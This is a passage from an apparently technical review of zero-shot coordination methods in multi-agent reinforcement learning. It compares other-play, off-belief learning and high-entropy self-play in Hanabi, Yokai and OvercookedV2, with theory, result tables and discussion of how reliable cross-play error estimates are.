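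Cui and colleagues offer two explanations. A partner that is still learning leads the agent into a wider range of positions than a frozen one does. Its moves also reveal less about the hidden cards, because the way it plays keeps changing, so the agent has to rely more on grounded information. To test the second explanation, they trained one belief model on the finished level-1 policy and another on ten snapshots from that policy's training. The second model predicted hidden cards less accurately, with a cross-entropy of 1.70 compared with 1.58 (lower is better).

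They then added one more agent, which trained alongside the five levels and partnered with all of them, mostly the top two. It reached an SP of 23.40 and an XP of 23.29, not far below the 23.76 that off-belief learning achieved in 2021. A version in which each level trained with a mix of all the levels below it did worse, with an XP of 21.42 at level 5.

In principle, the random starting policy also determines the result of k-level reasoning, except for ties and positions that the level below never reaches. Synchronous training made the runs agree much more closely in Hanabi, but designers who copied it would have to choose how often to update the partners and when to stop. The experiments all used the same program, so they don't show how much those choices matter.

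## The rival view that ordinary training with more randomness is enough

Other-play needs a list of symmetries, and off-belief learning needs a belief model and a simulator that can replace hidden cards. In *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2026, a revision of their 2025 paper), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues get similar agreement in Hanabi from ordinary self-play by raising one setting, the bonus for acting randomly. Most programs of this type already have this bonus, but designers usually keep it very small.

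### The bonus and what it balances

Entropy measures how random a choice is. If an agent picks action a with probability π(a), the entropy is

Ent(π) = −(the sum of π(a) log π(a) over all actions a).

A policy's entropy is zero if the agent always picks the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often. With an entropy bonus, policy-gradient methods train the agent to act more randomly as well as to get a higher return. The entropy coefficient α sets the weight of the bonus, and a typical value is 0.01.

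Training comes to rest when the two forces balance. If the program stores a separate set of probabilities for every history, this happens when

π(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/α) / the sum of exp(Q(b | τⁱ)/α) over all legal actions b.

Off-belief learning uses the same formula, with the temperature T in place of α, but its values Q depend on a belief about the past that comes from a fixed reference policy. Here, as in self-play, that belief comes from π itself. In a turn-based game, the balance points are therefore exactly the fixed points of off-belief learning at temperature α.

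When α is small, a game can have many equilibria, including both light codes in the cat-and-dog game. Off-belief learning deals with this by starting from random play and moving up in levels, whereas Forkel and colleagues raise α until only one equilibrium is left.

### A game with three actions

Their simplest example is a game in which two players choose at the same moment and both receive the points shown.

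| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play agents learn to match on either action 1 or action 2, which scores 2. If training runs split evenly between the two, agents from different runs score 2 half the time and −2 half the time, averaging 0. Players who always choose action 3 score 1 with anyone.

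Suppose a player's partner chooses action 1 slightly more often than action 2, by a difference of d. Action 1 then earns the player 4d more than action 2, so the player leans towards action 1 as well. If p is the probability of each of the first two actions, the player's lean is about 4pd/α by the formula above. The lean grows if 4p is greater than α and disappears if 4p is smaller. The two are equal at α ≈ 1.10, which fits the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2 that Forkel and colleagues found in their experiment.

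At α = 1.0, an agent might choose action 1 about 48% of the time, action 2 about 11% and action 3 about 41%. Another run might swap the percentages for actions 1 and 2. At α = 1.2, every run reaches the same policy, which chooses actions 1 and 2 about 28% of the time each and action 3 about 44%.

The second policy agrees across runs, but it scores only about 0.69 because the agents still often choose the first two actions. Forkel and colleagues recover the lost points with greedification, which replaces the trained policy with one that always takes the most probable action, or chooses with equal probability among actions that tie. At α = 1.2, both agents then always choose action 3 and score 1. At α = 1.0, greedification turns a slight preference into a fixed convention, and agents with opposite preferences score −2.

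Greedification works because the balance formula gives better actions higher probabilities. The agent can choose inferior actions most of the time during training, as long as the best action is the most probable one. But "best" here means best with a partner who also acts randomly much of the time, and a different action may be best with a greedified partner.

### Why enough randomness leaves one policy

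Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP of finite size has a finite threshold for α. Above it, training has a single resting point, which is symmetry-equivariant, and reaches it from any starting policy. The theorem assumes that the program stores separate numbers, called logits, for every action after every history. A logit of zero for every action means no preference. The theorem also assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The proof has four main steps:

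1. *Leave out the rewards.* Dividing everything by α gives the rewards a weight of 1/α. If that weight were zero, only the bonus would act, and the one resting point would be to choose completely at random.
2. *Add a small amount of reward.* Near random play, the bonus pulls every small deviation back. A standard result, the implicit function theorem, then shows that a small enough reward weight moves the resting point slightly without creating a second one nearby. Training that starts nearby ends there.
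3. *Rule out resting points further away.* The bonus pulls harder on larger logits, while the pull of the rewards has an upper limit because the game is finite. All logits therefore shrink until they are at most a fixed multiple of 1/α. If α is large enough, this brings every run into the region covered by step 2.
4. *Relabel the result.* A symmetry of the task turns one resting point into another. Since there is only one, every symmetry must leave it unchanged.

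The last step uses the same argument that shows why exact off-belief learning treats all colours alike. The proof doesn't give the threshold for any particular game or show that the policy above it is any good. With a large enough α, the agents move almost at random.

An earlier version of the theorem included the claim that training with finite steps and noisy gradient estimates would almost surely reach the same policy. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and haven't been able to repair it, though they still conjecture that the claim is true. Actual training in Hanabi takes finite, noisy steps and uses neural networks instead of a separate entry for every history. The theorem therefore suggests what might happen in large games, but only experiments can show whether it does.

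The theorem also depends on how the program applies the entropy bonus. The usual version rewards randomness only in the current choice, whereas maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds up the randomness over the whole game, which gives agents a reason to steer towards situations with more options. Forkel and colleagues modify the three-action game so that a score of 2 leads to a second round, where each player picks one of ten actions that all earn nothing. If both players choose at random in the first round, their total entropy is about 3.2. If both choose action 1 nine times in ten and split the rest equally between the other two, they reach the second round much more often and their total entropy rises to about 4.5. The same is true of action 2, so raising α in this version strengthens the incentive to settle on one of these two actions.

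### The Hanabi results

For Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO, which had an XP of only 4.02 in Muglich and colleagues' experiments. They first trained two-player agents with ten values of α from 0.01 to 0.10. XP was highest at α = 0.05, so they trained new agents at that value to avoid reporting the score of a lucky set. They also used α = 0.05 with three and four players, and 0.08 with five.

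They also tried two network designs with LSTM layers, which let an agent remember earlier parts of the game. The standard design feeds everything the agent sees into the memory, while the public-private design, which off-belief learning also uses, feeds in only information that all players share. Each cell in the table gives SP and then XP, after greedification.

| Training | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
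|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, α = 0.01 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.09 / 0.32 |
| Standard network, higher α | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 23.32 / 21.27 |
| Public-private network, higher α | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.55 / 24.30 | 23.73 / 23.59 |
| Off-belief learning, new version | 24.35 / 24.30 | 24.48 / 24.47 | – | – |

With two players, the higher α lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the score with strangers by 9 points. With four players, agents trained at α = 0.01 scored almost nothing with strangers, while those trained at 0.05 lost only about a quarter of a point. The previous cross-play records were 24.30 with two players and 23.02 with three, both set by versions of off-belief learning.

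Some deals make a perfect score of 25 impossible, so two-player scores have little room to improve. Forkel and colleagues take the remaining gaps in games with more players as a sign that the threshold there is slightly above the values they used.

These results come from only four runs per entry with two to four players, and five with five players. A single run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor with two players, and more than 60, 80 and 100 hours with three, four and five. The researchers therefore followed the usual practice of pairing every run with every other, but they warn that this makes the error margins unreliable because the same runs appear in many pairings. The problem is especially clear with four players, where every cross-play game uses one agent from each of the same four runs and only their order varies. A fifth run with other habits could have changed the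 result.

The two-player figure is more reliable because three sets of four runs at α = 0.05, including one set with the public-private network, had XP scores of 24.45, 24.46 and 24.48. The lead of 0.15 over off-belief learning is probably real, but it is too small to matter much in play.

### Settings that can undo the agreement

The necessary α varies widely between games. In a small game that meets the theorem's assumptions, doubling all the rewards also doubles the threshold. Designers facing an unknown task therefore can't set α in advance, but they can agree on a procedure for finding it. Each designer trains several runs at each of a series of increasing α values, greedifies them, and stops when XP between their own runs matches SP.

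Two designers who follow the procedure may still stop at different values of α. Forkel and colleagues tested this by pairing two-player Hanabi agents trained with different values, using 40 agents for each network design. Agents worked together almost perfectly if both values were high enough and close to each other. Small differences in α should therefore do little harm in Hanabi, though the policy changes gradually as α rises.

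Agents without memory, which saw only the latest observation, needed a much higher α than agents with memory before separate runs agreed. Forkel and colleagues suggest that such agents struggle to work out what a partner means because they can't relate a hint to earlier moves, so they have to rely on very specialised conventions that convey the whole message in one observation.

The setting λ also matters. PPO programs train a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. The program relies heavily on these predictions when λ = 0, and on the rewards the agents later earned when λ = 1. If the critic happens to overrate red hints, the agent can learn to prefer them. The table shows SP and then XP for two-player Hanabi, again with four runs per entry.

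| λ | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24.43 / 5.58 | 24.43 / 7.94 | 24.16 / 22.13 |
| 0.80 | 24.41 / 14.36 | 24.51 / 16.18 | 24.35 / 24.32 |
| 0.90 | 24.18 / 22.78 | 24.47 / 24.48 | 24.14 / 24.13 |
| 0.95 | 24.16 / 22.59 | 24.31 / 24.23 | 14.99 / 14.99 |
| 1.00 | 23.52 / 23.14 | 14.96 / 14.96 | 10.07 / 10.07 |

At α = 0.05, λ = 0.80 has the highest self-play score in the table, so a designer who chose λ by that score would pick it, but its agents score more than 8 points lower with independently trained partners. The right amount of randomness also depends on λ. Raising α to 0.10 restores agreement between independently trained agents at λ = 0.80 but lowers the score by more than 9 points at λ = 0.95.

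The entry for α = 0.01 and λ = 0.90 has an XP of 22.78, but the same settings had an XP of 15.45 in the main experiment. Ordinary training with little randomness therefore seems to vary a lot between sets of four runs, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

### Games where the randomness does damage

Forkel and colleagues describe two small games in which their method can't find the best symmetry-equivariant policy. In one, two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. They earn 3 if they match on action 1 or action 2, 2 if they match on action 3, and nothing otherwise.

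If α is high, both players choose almost at random, so each action matches about a third of the time. Actions 1 and 2 are then worth about 1 point each and action 3 about 0.67, so the agents prefer the first two equally and the third less. After greedification, they choose between actions 1 and 2 at random and score 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. They would score 2 if both always chose action 3. Other-play finds that policy because it compares the scores of complete policies under relabelling. High entropy would likewise lead agents away from the 0.9 lever in the ten-lever game.

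The other example changes the payoffs of the cat-and-dog game. Bob now gets 1 point instead of 0.5 for declining to guess, and Alice loses 3 points instead of 5 for removing the barrier. The best policy that doesn't favour either light code is for Alice to remove the barrier and Bob to guess correctly, which scores 7 points.

At α = 8.1, when Bob sees the pet, he guesses correctly about 71% of the time, declines 23% and guesses wrong 6%. He then earns about 6.7 points on average, so removing the barrier is worth about 3.7 to Alice, compared with 1 for ending the game and less than 0.4 for using the light. But the large bonus for randomness makes her remove the barrier only about a third of the time, and the pair averages about 1.6 points. After greedification, she always removes it, he always guesses correctly, and they score 7.

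The light codes disappear when α reaches about 8.0. Suppose Alice turns the light on slightly more often for cats. Bob then guesses "cat" slightly more often when it is on, which gives Alice a reason to increase her bias. Each round of this feedback multiplies the bias by 200g/α², where g is the probability that Bob guesses "cat" on seeing the light. At α = 8, g is about 0.32 and the multiplier is almost exactly 1, below which the bias shrinks instead of growing. The same feedback turned small errors into codes at higher levels of off-belief learning. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, traces of a code remained at α = 7.9 but not at 8.1, which agrees with the calculation.

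The traces did no harm at 7.5, 7.7 and 7.9. Bob still preferred one reading of the light, but Alice's most probable action was already to remove the barrier, so she never used the light once her policy was made greedy. The threshold that matters in practice is therefore the one for the greedy policy, which can be lower.

If removing the barrier instead subtracts 8 points, the best policy without a light code is still to remove it, for a score of 10 − 8 = 2. But at α = 8.1, Bob still earns only 6.7 points after seeing the pet, so removing the barrier would give a total of −1.3, and Alice ends the game for 1 point instead. She would remove the barrier only if Bob earned more than 9 points, which requires an α below about 4. The light codes are still strong at that value, so training settles on one of them. No value of α both eliminates the codes and keeps Bob reliable enough for Alice to remove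 the barrier.

Off-belief learning with a low temperature does find the 2-point policy, because Alice can still count on a competent reply. She can't under high entropy, which makes past and future actions equally noisy.

Benintendi and colleagues tested the method on their five-card matching game and raised α as far as 100,000. Agents from different runs never matched more often than chance, which no policy can beat in this game without the attention signal that the researchers later added. But at every value tested, agents from the same run still matched each other more often after greedification than they matched agents from other runs. In theory, a high α should make all five cards equally likely and leave no preference for greedification to amplify. But two probabilities in a trained network are almost never exactly equal, so greedification probably turned a tiny accidental preference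 into a fixed choice that only agents from the same run shared.

In a foraging game where two agents must collect apples together, high entropy improved both self-play (SP) and cross-play (XP) scores, but SP stayed above XP throughout. In OvercookedV2, XP caught up with SP only when the entropy coefficient α was high enough to lower SP substantially. In the card game Yokai, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between SP and XP only at values of α where agents could hardly learn.

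### Were the special methods needed?

Designers don't need other-play or off-belief learning if they only want separate runs of one program to agree in Hanabi. With two players, ordinary training with a larger bonus for randomness did slightly better than off-belief learning and used much less computation. With three players, it did about as well.

The evidence against other-play is less direct because Forkel and colleagues didn't include the method in their Hanabi comparison. The 12 other-play agents in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) had an SP of 23.1 and an XP of 16.88, close to the XP of 15.32 that Hu and colleagues reported in 2020. An XP of 16.88 is far below the 24.45 of Forkel and colleagues' agents, but those newer agents also had a different learning algorithm and 10 billion steps of training. The gains from rebuilding off-belief learning on PPO suggest that better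 implementation alone can raise scores considerably.

The methods can also be combined. Wolski and colleagues trained other-play agents in Yokai with α set to 0.01 and 0.05, and the higher value gave better self-play scores with all three network designs they tried. Other-play would then handle the known symmetries, so α would not have to be high enough to remove them by itself.

Off-belief learning still has a stronger guarantee. Hu and colleagues prove that it gives a unique policy at every temperature above zero, so designers can keep the temperature low and lose few points to randomness. The entropy theorem guarantees a unique policy only above a threshold that nobody knows in advance, and the 8-point barrier shows that useful cooperation may already have collapsed before the temperature gets that high. Other-play doesn't guarantee a unique policy, but it looks for the policy that scores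 best between strangers among those it compares, while the entropy theorem guarantees nothing about scores. All three guarantees assume exact calculation.

Off-belief learning also gives designers some control over what agents read into each other's moves, because designers can stop training at any level. High-entropy agents almost certainly rely on conventions, since they score about 3 points more in Hanabi than the mostly grounded level-1 agents. The entropy theorem rules out colour codes but, like other-play, still allows a convention such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card".

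## Whether agreement survives new code and new games

Almost all the evidence for other-play, off-belief learning and high entropy comes from running a single program with different random seeds, usually on Hanabi. Separate designers would write their own programs for tasks they don't know in advance, so agreement between seeds is good evidence about their agents only if it persists when the code and the game change.

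### What two seeds have in common

Changing the seed changes only a program's starting weights and the random events during training. The network, the learning rate, the format in which agents see the game, and any bugs stay the same. Any of these can steer every run towards the same habit, which is probably why the Rainbow agents all used rank hints in the same way in Hanabi. Agents from another program might not share that habit.

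Small differences in code can greatly change an algorithm's results. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five public versions of PPO on 56 games. Three versions played better than humans in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. In a pilot study of another algorithm, DQN, they traced such differences to details that a published description might omit, such as when the program starts to reduce random exploration. When they repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of its algorithm, two of the three outcomes they checked reversed.

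Those comparisons measured how well single agents played, so they don't show whether different code leads to different conventions. Results from Hanabi suggest that it can. Other-play agents with more complicated networks agreed less, and Forkel and colleagues found that changing λ could lower cross-play scores by 8 points while self-play scores stayed the same.

Language models from different companies are closer to separate designers. Hayler and colleagues gave several of them a game in which two players must cross a narrow bridge. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 each devised a way to decide who goes first, but the two were incompatible, even though GPT-5.2 had called its own "widely compatible". Neither model was using other-play or off-belief learning, so the result isn't evidence against those methods.

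### Twelve scores from four runs

Researchers usually calculate error margins for XP as if all pairings were independent. These margins are unreliable, even for seeds of one program, because each run appears in many pairings. Four runs of a two-player game fill 12 off-diagonal entries in the cross-play matrix, and one unusual run affects six of them.

Forkel and colleagues point out that the average is still unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated experiments. However, the margin can be far off. If each run adds a fixed amount, good or bad, to the score of every pair it joins, the usual formula gives a margin about 3.3 times too small with four runs. With 12 runs, it is about 5.1 times too small, because the number of entries grows much faster than the number of runs.

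Their replacement uses each run only once:

1. Train 2m runs and divide them into m separate pairs.
2. For each pair j, average the returns from the two ways of seating the agents. Call this score Xⱼ.
3. Estimate XP as the mean of the m scores, X̄. The standard error is s/√m, where s² = the sum of (Xⱼ − X̄)² / (m − 1).

In a game with n players, each independent score requires n runs. Four runs of four-player Hanabi would therefore give only one score, with no way to estimate its error margin.

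This method makes the error margin valid, but it doesn't make a small sample informative. In the cat-and-dog game, each self-play run picks one of two light codes at random, and the true XP is 0. Four runs all pick the same code one time in eight, and the full matrix then shows a perfect XP of 10. If we divide the four runs into two separate pairs, both pairs match one time in four, and the estimate is 10 with a standard error of zero. Rarer conventions are even easier to miss. If one run in five settles on a different convention, a sample of four runs will include none of those runs about 41% of the time.

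A few odd seeds can also make a good method look bad. Wolski and colleagues trained one version of other-play from eight seeds, and three of the resulting agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. At least one of those three appears in 36 of the 56 entries in the matrix. The researchers warn that the usual method gives such seeds a disproportionate share of the pairings. But separate pairs drawn at random would include a weak seed just as often on average. The 36 poor scores can mislead because they look like overwhelming evidence against that version of the program, but all come from three unlucky runs.

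### Eleven versions of other-play

Wolski and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether agreement survives a change of code. They call the test cross-implementation cross-play. It compares two averages:

- *Within implementations:* take the ordinary XP between seeds of each version of the program, then average over the versions.
- *Across implementations:* pair agents from two different versions, average over their seeds, then average over all pairs of versions.

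If the details of the code lead to different conventions, the second average should be lower.

The researchers trained other-play agents with independent PPO in Yokai, a cooperative card game. They first tried three types of network, two with memory and one without, and two entropy coefficients. They then varied eight details that earlier work had found to matter for PPO:

- λ and the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count;
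- whether the learning rate falls during training;
- two limits on the size of updates, one for the whole network and one for the critic;
- how the program sets the starting weights;
- the number of hidden layers, and the number of batches into which the program splits its data.

This produced 22 implementations. The researchers trained each one with eight seeds, for a total of 176 joint policies. Each policy took up to nine hours to train on one graphics processor. They discarded the 11 implementations with an average self-play score below 5, since they could learn little about conventions from pairs that can't play the game. Designers could apply a similar filter by themselves, because measuring self-play doesn't require anyone else's agents.

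| Pairing | Average XP | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within implementations | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Across implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference is 0.04 points. The interval across implementations is probably too narrow, because each seed still appears in pairings with ten other implementations. The comparison could therefore have missed a gap of a few tenths of a point, but it would have shown a collapse in score like the ones between self-play agents in Hanabi.

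This is good evidence that other-play is robust to the settings of the learning algorithm. It doesn't show that the agents agree fully, because other-play agents in Yokai lose points when they are paired with an independently trained agent from the same program, and they lose no more with one from a different program.

The test covers one game, one method and one base algorithm, and the same team wrote all the versions. The versions also shared the choices that separate designers seem most likely to make differently, such as which symmetries to include and how to present the game to the agent. Treutlein and colleagues wanted designers to share only high-level ideas, which would leave both choices open.

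This study did not test off-belief learning or Q-learning, the type of algorithm used in the original versions of both other-play and off-belief learning. The filter would also need to change for off-belief learning, whose agents have so far averaged less than 5 in Yokai self-play.

### A game where hints can be false

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, turned Yokai into a test for zero-shot coordination because scores in Hanabi had come close to the maximum. In the version that they and Wolski and colleagues used most, two players start with nine face-down cards, three in each of three colours. They win if the cards of each colour end up in one connected group. On each turn, a player does three things:

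1. Look privately at two cards.
2. Move one card, keeping all the cards connected by their sides.
3. Turn over a new hint card, or place one that is already face up on a coloured card. Nobody can move or look at that coloured card afterwards.

A hint card shows one or more colours, and a player may place it on a card of any colour, so a hint can be ambiguous or false. The game ends when the players have placed all four hints. A player can also end it at the start of a turn, but the team loses if the colours are not yet grouped. A winning team gets 5 points for each hint still face down, 2 for each one turned over but not placed, and 1 for each correct hint on a card, and loses 1 for each wrong one. Teams therefore earn high scores by ending the game early. Using all four hints correctly earns 4 points, while stopping after six turns with three correct hints on cards and one face down earns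 8.

To stop early, players have to learn from each other's moves. Suppose Bob already knows that card 1 is blue. Alice looks at cards 1 and 2, then moves card 1 next to card 2. Bob can see which cards she looked at but not their colours. If he assumes that she is grouping matching cards, he can infer that card 2 is also blue.

Hanabi requires less of this than Yokai, because its hints are always true and each hidden card stays in a known slot. In Yokai, no player sees the whole board, the cards move, and someone has to judge when the team knows enough to stop.

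Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 runs of each method. To separate coordination from memory, they kept showing each agent the colours of the cards it had already looked at. The last column gives the share of early endings that were wins when agents from different runs played together.

| Method | SP | XP | Early endings that won, XP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 50% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 69% |
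| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 83% |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 76% |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 75% |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 73% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 78% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 75% |

When paired with strangers, agents trained with any of the methods scored higher than agents trained with ordinary self-play, but they all still scored lower with strangers than with their training partners. Five people who played 25 games in pairs scored an average of 5.7 without the memory aid. They met in person and had a practice round, so their score is only roughly comparable with the agents' scores.

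Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that the ranking from Hanabi is reversed, with other-play first and off-belief learning last. Other-play clearly beats off-belief learning, but its lead over high entropy is unclear because it is smaller than the standard error on the high-entropy score, which is 0.8 points.

**Other-play and the list of symmetries.** The colours in Yokai are interchangeable, as in Hanabi, and turning the board by 90, 180 or 270 degrees also leaves the rules unchanged. Agents trained with both kinds of relabelling had an XP of 4.8, as did agents trained with rotations alone. Agents trained with colours alone had an XP of only 2.1, so designers who reused the list of symmetries from Hanabi would have lost more than half of the XP. They could not have detected this loss from the self-play score, which was higher with colours alone, at 7.6.

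Even the longer list omits mirroring the board, which leaves the rules unchanged. Other-play could therefore still leave agents with incompatible habits, such as one building clockwise and another anticlockwise.

Other-play also needed the right amount of randomness (α). Its cross-play score was 1.1 at α = 0.01, 4.2 at 0.03 and 4.8 at 0.05, but at 0.08 the agents learned nothing useful and scored zero. Self-play with α = 0.05 scored only 1.6 in cross-play, so relabelling was still responsible for most of the improvement.

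**High entropy.** Forkel and colleagues used this same version of Yokai, with 16 runs at each value of α, and closed the gap only at values where agents could hardly learn. Greedification recovers many of the lost points in Hanabi, but it didn't in Yokai. The researchers say other settings might do better, but they suspect that no coordination is possible above the threshold in Yokai.

The likely reason is that a partner that often acts at random isn't worth trusting, which is also why high entropy failed in the cat-and-dog game with an 8-point barrier. Ending a game of Yokai early helps only if the partner's moves are reliable, and a single misplaced hint can make the game unwinnable.

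Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that agents in the three-player game could play as well with strangers as with their training partners and still play badly. High-entropy agents scored 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play, but they ended every game on the first move and won only 3 or 4% of the time, when the cards happened to start in the right places. Other-play agents scored 1.2 in cross-play with three players and 0.2 with four. In the full two-player game with 16 cards, ordinary agents scored zero even with their own partners.

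In theory, level-1 agents trained with off-belief learning should be identical across runs, since players in Yokai move one at a time and the game has a maximum length. The measured gap of 1.7 points must therefore come from the approximations in training. Ruhdorfer and colleagues had to adapt the method to Yokai's four-step turns. Each imagined continuation takes eight steps instead of the two in Hanabi, which made training compute-intensive and forced them to run fewer games in parallel.

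Yokai also gives the method less grounded information to start from. A random player is as likely to put a blue hint on a red card as on a blue one, so a level-1 agent learns nothing about colours from hints. Level 2 should be able to do much better, because level-1 players earn points for correct hints and so have a reason to place them truthfully. Yet SP rose by only 0.3 from level 1 to level 2, and XP didn't rise at all. This appears to be the first version of off-belief learning outside Hanabi, so better belief models might still change the result.

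The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the cards' colours from the agents' internal memory. For every method, the classifiers were less accurate when the agent was playing with a stranger, which suggests that agents keep track of the board less well when they can't follow their partner's signals.

### When strangers fail for other reasons

XP can be low even when agents' conventions don't conflict. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. Alice presses one of several buttons, each with its own two bulbs. The odd-numbered bulb lights for one animal and the even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can always work out the animal from the bulb, so the players don't need a convention. Self-play agents still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with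 an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

The same weakness explains much of the gap in the original Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that researchers often use to test coordination. Gessler and colleagues collected positions from games between mixed pairs and used them as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so agents from different pairs couldn't develop shared conventions by playing together. The gap fell from 118 points to 71 in one kitchen, from 104 to 44 in another and from 61 to 8 in a third. Separate designers couldn't copy this method exactly, because they would have to exchange agents to collect the positions.

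This complicates one of the results in favour of high entropy. Forkel and colleagues found that XP in the original Overcooked could keep improving up to α = 0.50, but some of that gain may come from random moves that take agents into unfamiliar positions, without involving any convention.

In OvercookedV2, agents do need to communicate, because each sees only part of the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues designed three types of kitchen. In the "grounded" type, an agent can give up points to show its partner the recipe, much like removing the barrier in the cat-and-dog game. In the "test-time" type, agents learn whether a dish was right only after delivering it, so they have to work out a code as they play. In the "demo" type, an agent can show what to cook only by starting to cook it. The table gives averages over ten runs, and scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

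| Kitchen | Self-play, XP | Self-play with extra starting positions, XP | Other-play, XP | Other-play, SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 122 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 121 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 121 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 175 |
| Demo, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 149 |
| Demo, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 162 |

Other-play had a higher XP than ordinary self-play in all six kitchens, but in the first four it did little more than avoid large losses. The researchers relabelled only the ingredients, which leaves many conventions intact. An agent could signal the recipe by putting the right ingredient on a counter, or by putting out the wrong one as a warning. Both conventions work whatever the ingredients are called, so other-play gives agents no basis for choosing between them. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning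 to do well in the grounded kitchens and poorly in the test-time ones, but they didn't test it.

Benintendi and colleagues raised other-play's XP in the simple demo kitchen from 47 to 116.8 by centring the agent's view on the agent itself. Ordinary training improved by almost as much, scoring about 68 points more in their experiments than in the table. Within each team's results, other-play scored only 11 to 13 points more than ordinary training. The way a program presents the game to its agents therefore seems to matter more here than the choice of method, and it is one of the details that Wolski and colleagues held fixed. High entropy had an XP of 125.3 in the newer experiments, but the margins of error are too wide to rank it above other-play.

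### What depends on Hanabi

The uniqueness theorems for off-belief learning and high entropy apply well beyond Hanabi, but experiments in Yokai show that trained agents can fall far short of the agreement the theorems predict. The practical finding that has held up best is only that all three methods usually help agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners better than ordinary self-play does.

Near-perfect agreement with almost no loss of performance has so far been shown only in Hanabi. Hanabi's rules guarantee that hints are true, and permuting the colours covers the obvious symmetries. A team also earns a point for each successful card, so agents can do well while still acting somewhat randomly in training. Of these advantages, Yokai has only the interchangeable colours. Researchers have also spent years improving their methods on Hanabi, which favours methods that happen to suit that game.

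The evidence on new code has the opposite limitation, since it comes from Yokai and covers only other-play. It supports using seeds as a stand-in for programs that differ in their learning settings. But the results from Yokai and OvercookedV2 give good reason to expect less agreement than a test between seeds would suggest when programs differ in their symmetries or in what they show the agent.

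## Whether the methods agree with one another and with people

If a task singles out a convention, agents trained by other good methods should also reach it, and people probably should too. Tests that pair agents from different seeds, or different versions of one program, can't show whether this happens. In Hanabi, researchers have tested it by pairing agents with different kinds of agents, with people and with imitations of people.

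### Three unfamiliar partners

For their off-belief learning paper, Hu and colleagues prepared three partners that the off-belief agents never met in training:

- *The rank bot* is an other-play agent. Most other-play runs learn to signal a playable card by naming its rank.
- *The colour bot* signals by colour. Other-play runs rarely learn this by themselves, so the researchers gave the agent extra reward for colour hints during the first half of training and then withdrew it. They also removed the last action from what the agent sees, which made the results more consistent.
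- *The clone bot* imitates people. It learned to predict players' moves from 240,954 two-player games on the website Board Game Arena, and it averages 21.01 with a copy of itself.

Suppose the red stack has reached 2 and Bob has just drawn the red 3. A partner who signals by rank says "3", and one who signals by colour says "red". Bob will know to play the card only if he shares his partner's habit.

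| Method | With rank bot | With colour bot | With clone bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

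The researchers picked the rank bot at random from the same five other-play runs they were testing, so other-play's score of 22.81 with it doesn't show agreement between methods. If that average includes the bot's games with its own copy, at about 24.1 points, the other four runs averaged about 22.5, close to other-play's usual cross-play score. The colour and clone bots are a fairer test. Level 4 of off-belief learning beats other-play by about 18 points with the colour bot and 8 with the clone bot.

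Hu and colleagues found that the clone bot acts on both colour and rank, depending on the situation, and that the level-4 agents do much the same. Even so, the level-4 agents score over 4 points lower with the clone than the clone scores with itself. Other-play agents rely almost entirely on rank, which probably explains much of why they play poorly with the clone.

### Rank for one method, colour for the other

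Agents trained at higher levels of off-belief learning score steadily better with the colour bot. But their score with the rank bot peaks at level 2 and then falls by about 1.5 points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference.

Fukushima and Puphal's comparison of actual and predicted failures suggests why. At level 1, 18% of the agents' plays used a card whose colour the partner had just named, and these plays failed about 1 percentage point less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. At level 5, 40% of plays used such a card, and they failed 40 percentage points less often than predicted. These plays account for three quarters of the level-5 agents' total advantage over the prediction. Off-belief agents therefore come to treat a colour hint as a signal to play, much as the colour bot does.

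Hu and colleagues don't explain why other-play tends towards rank hints, but the relabelling may be the reason. It scrambles the names of the colours during training but not the ranks, so agents can attach meanings to the five fixed ranks and are likely to learn those meanings first.

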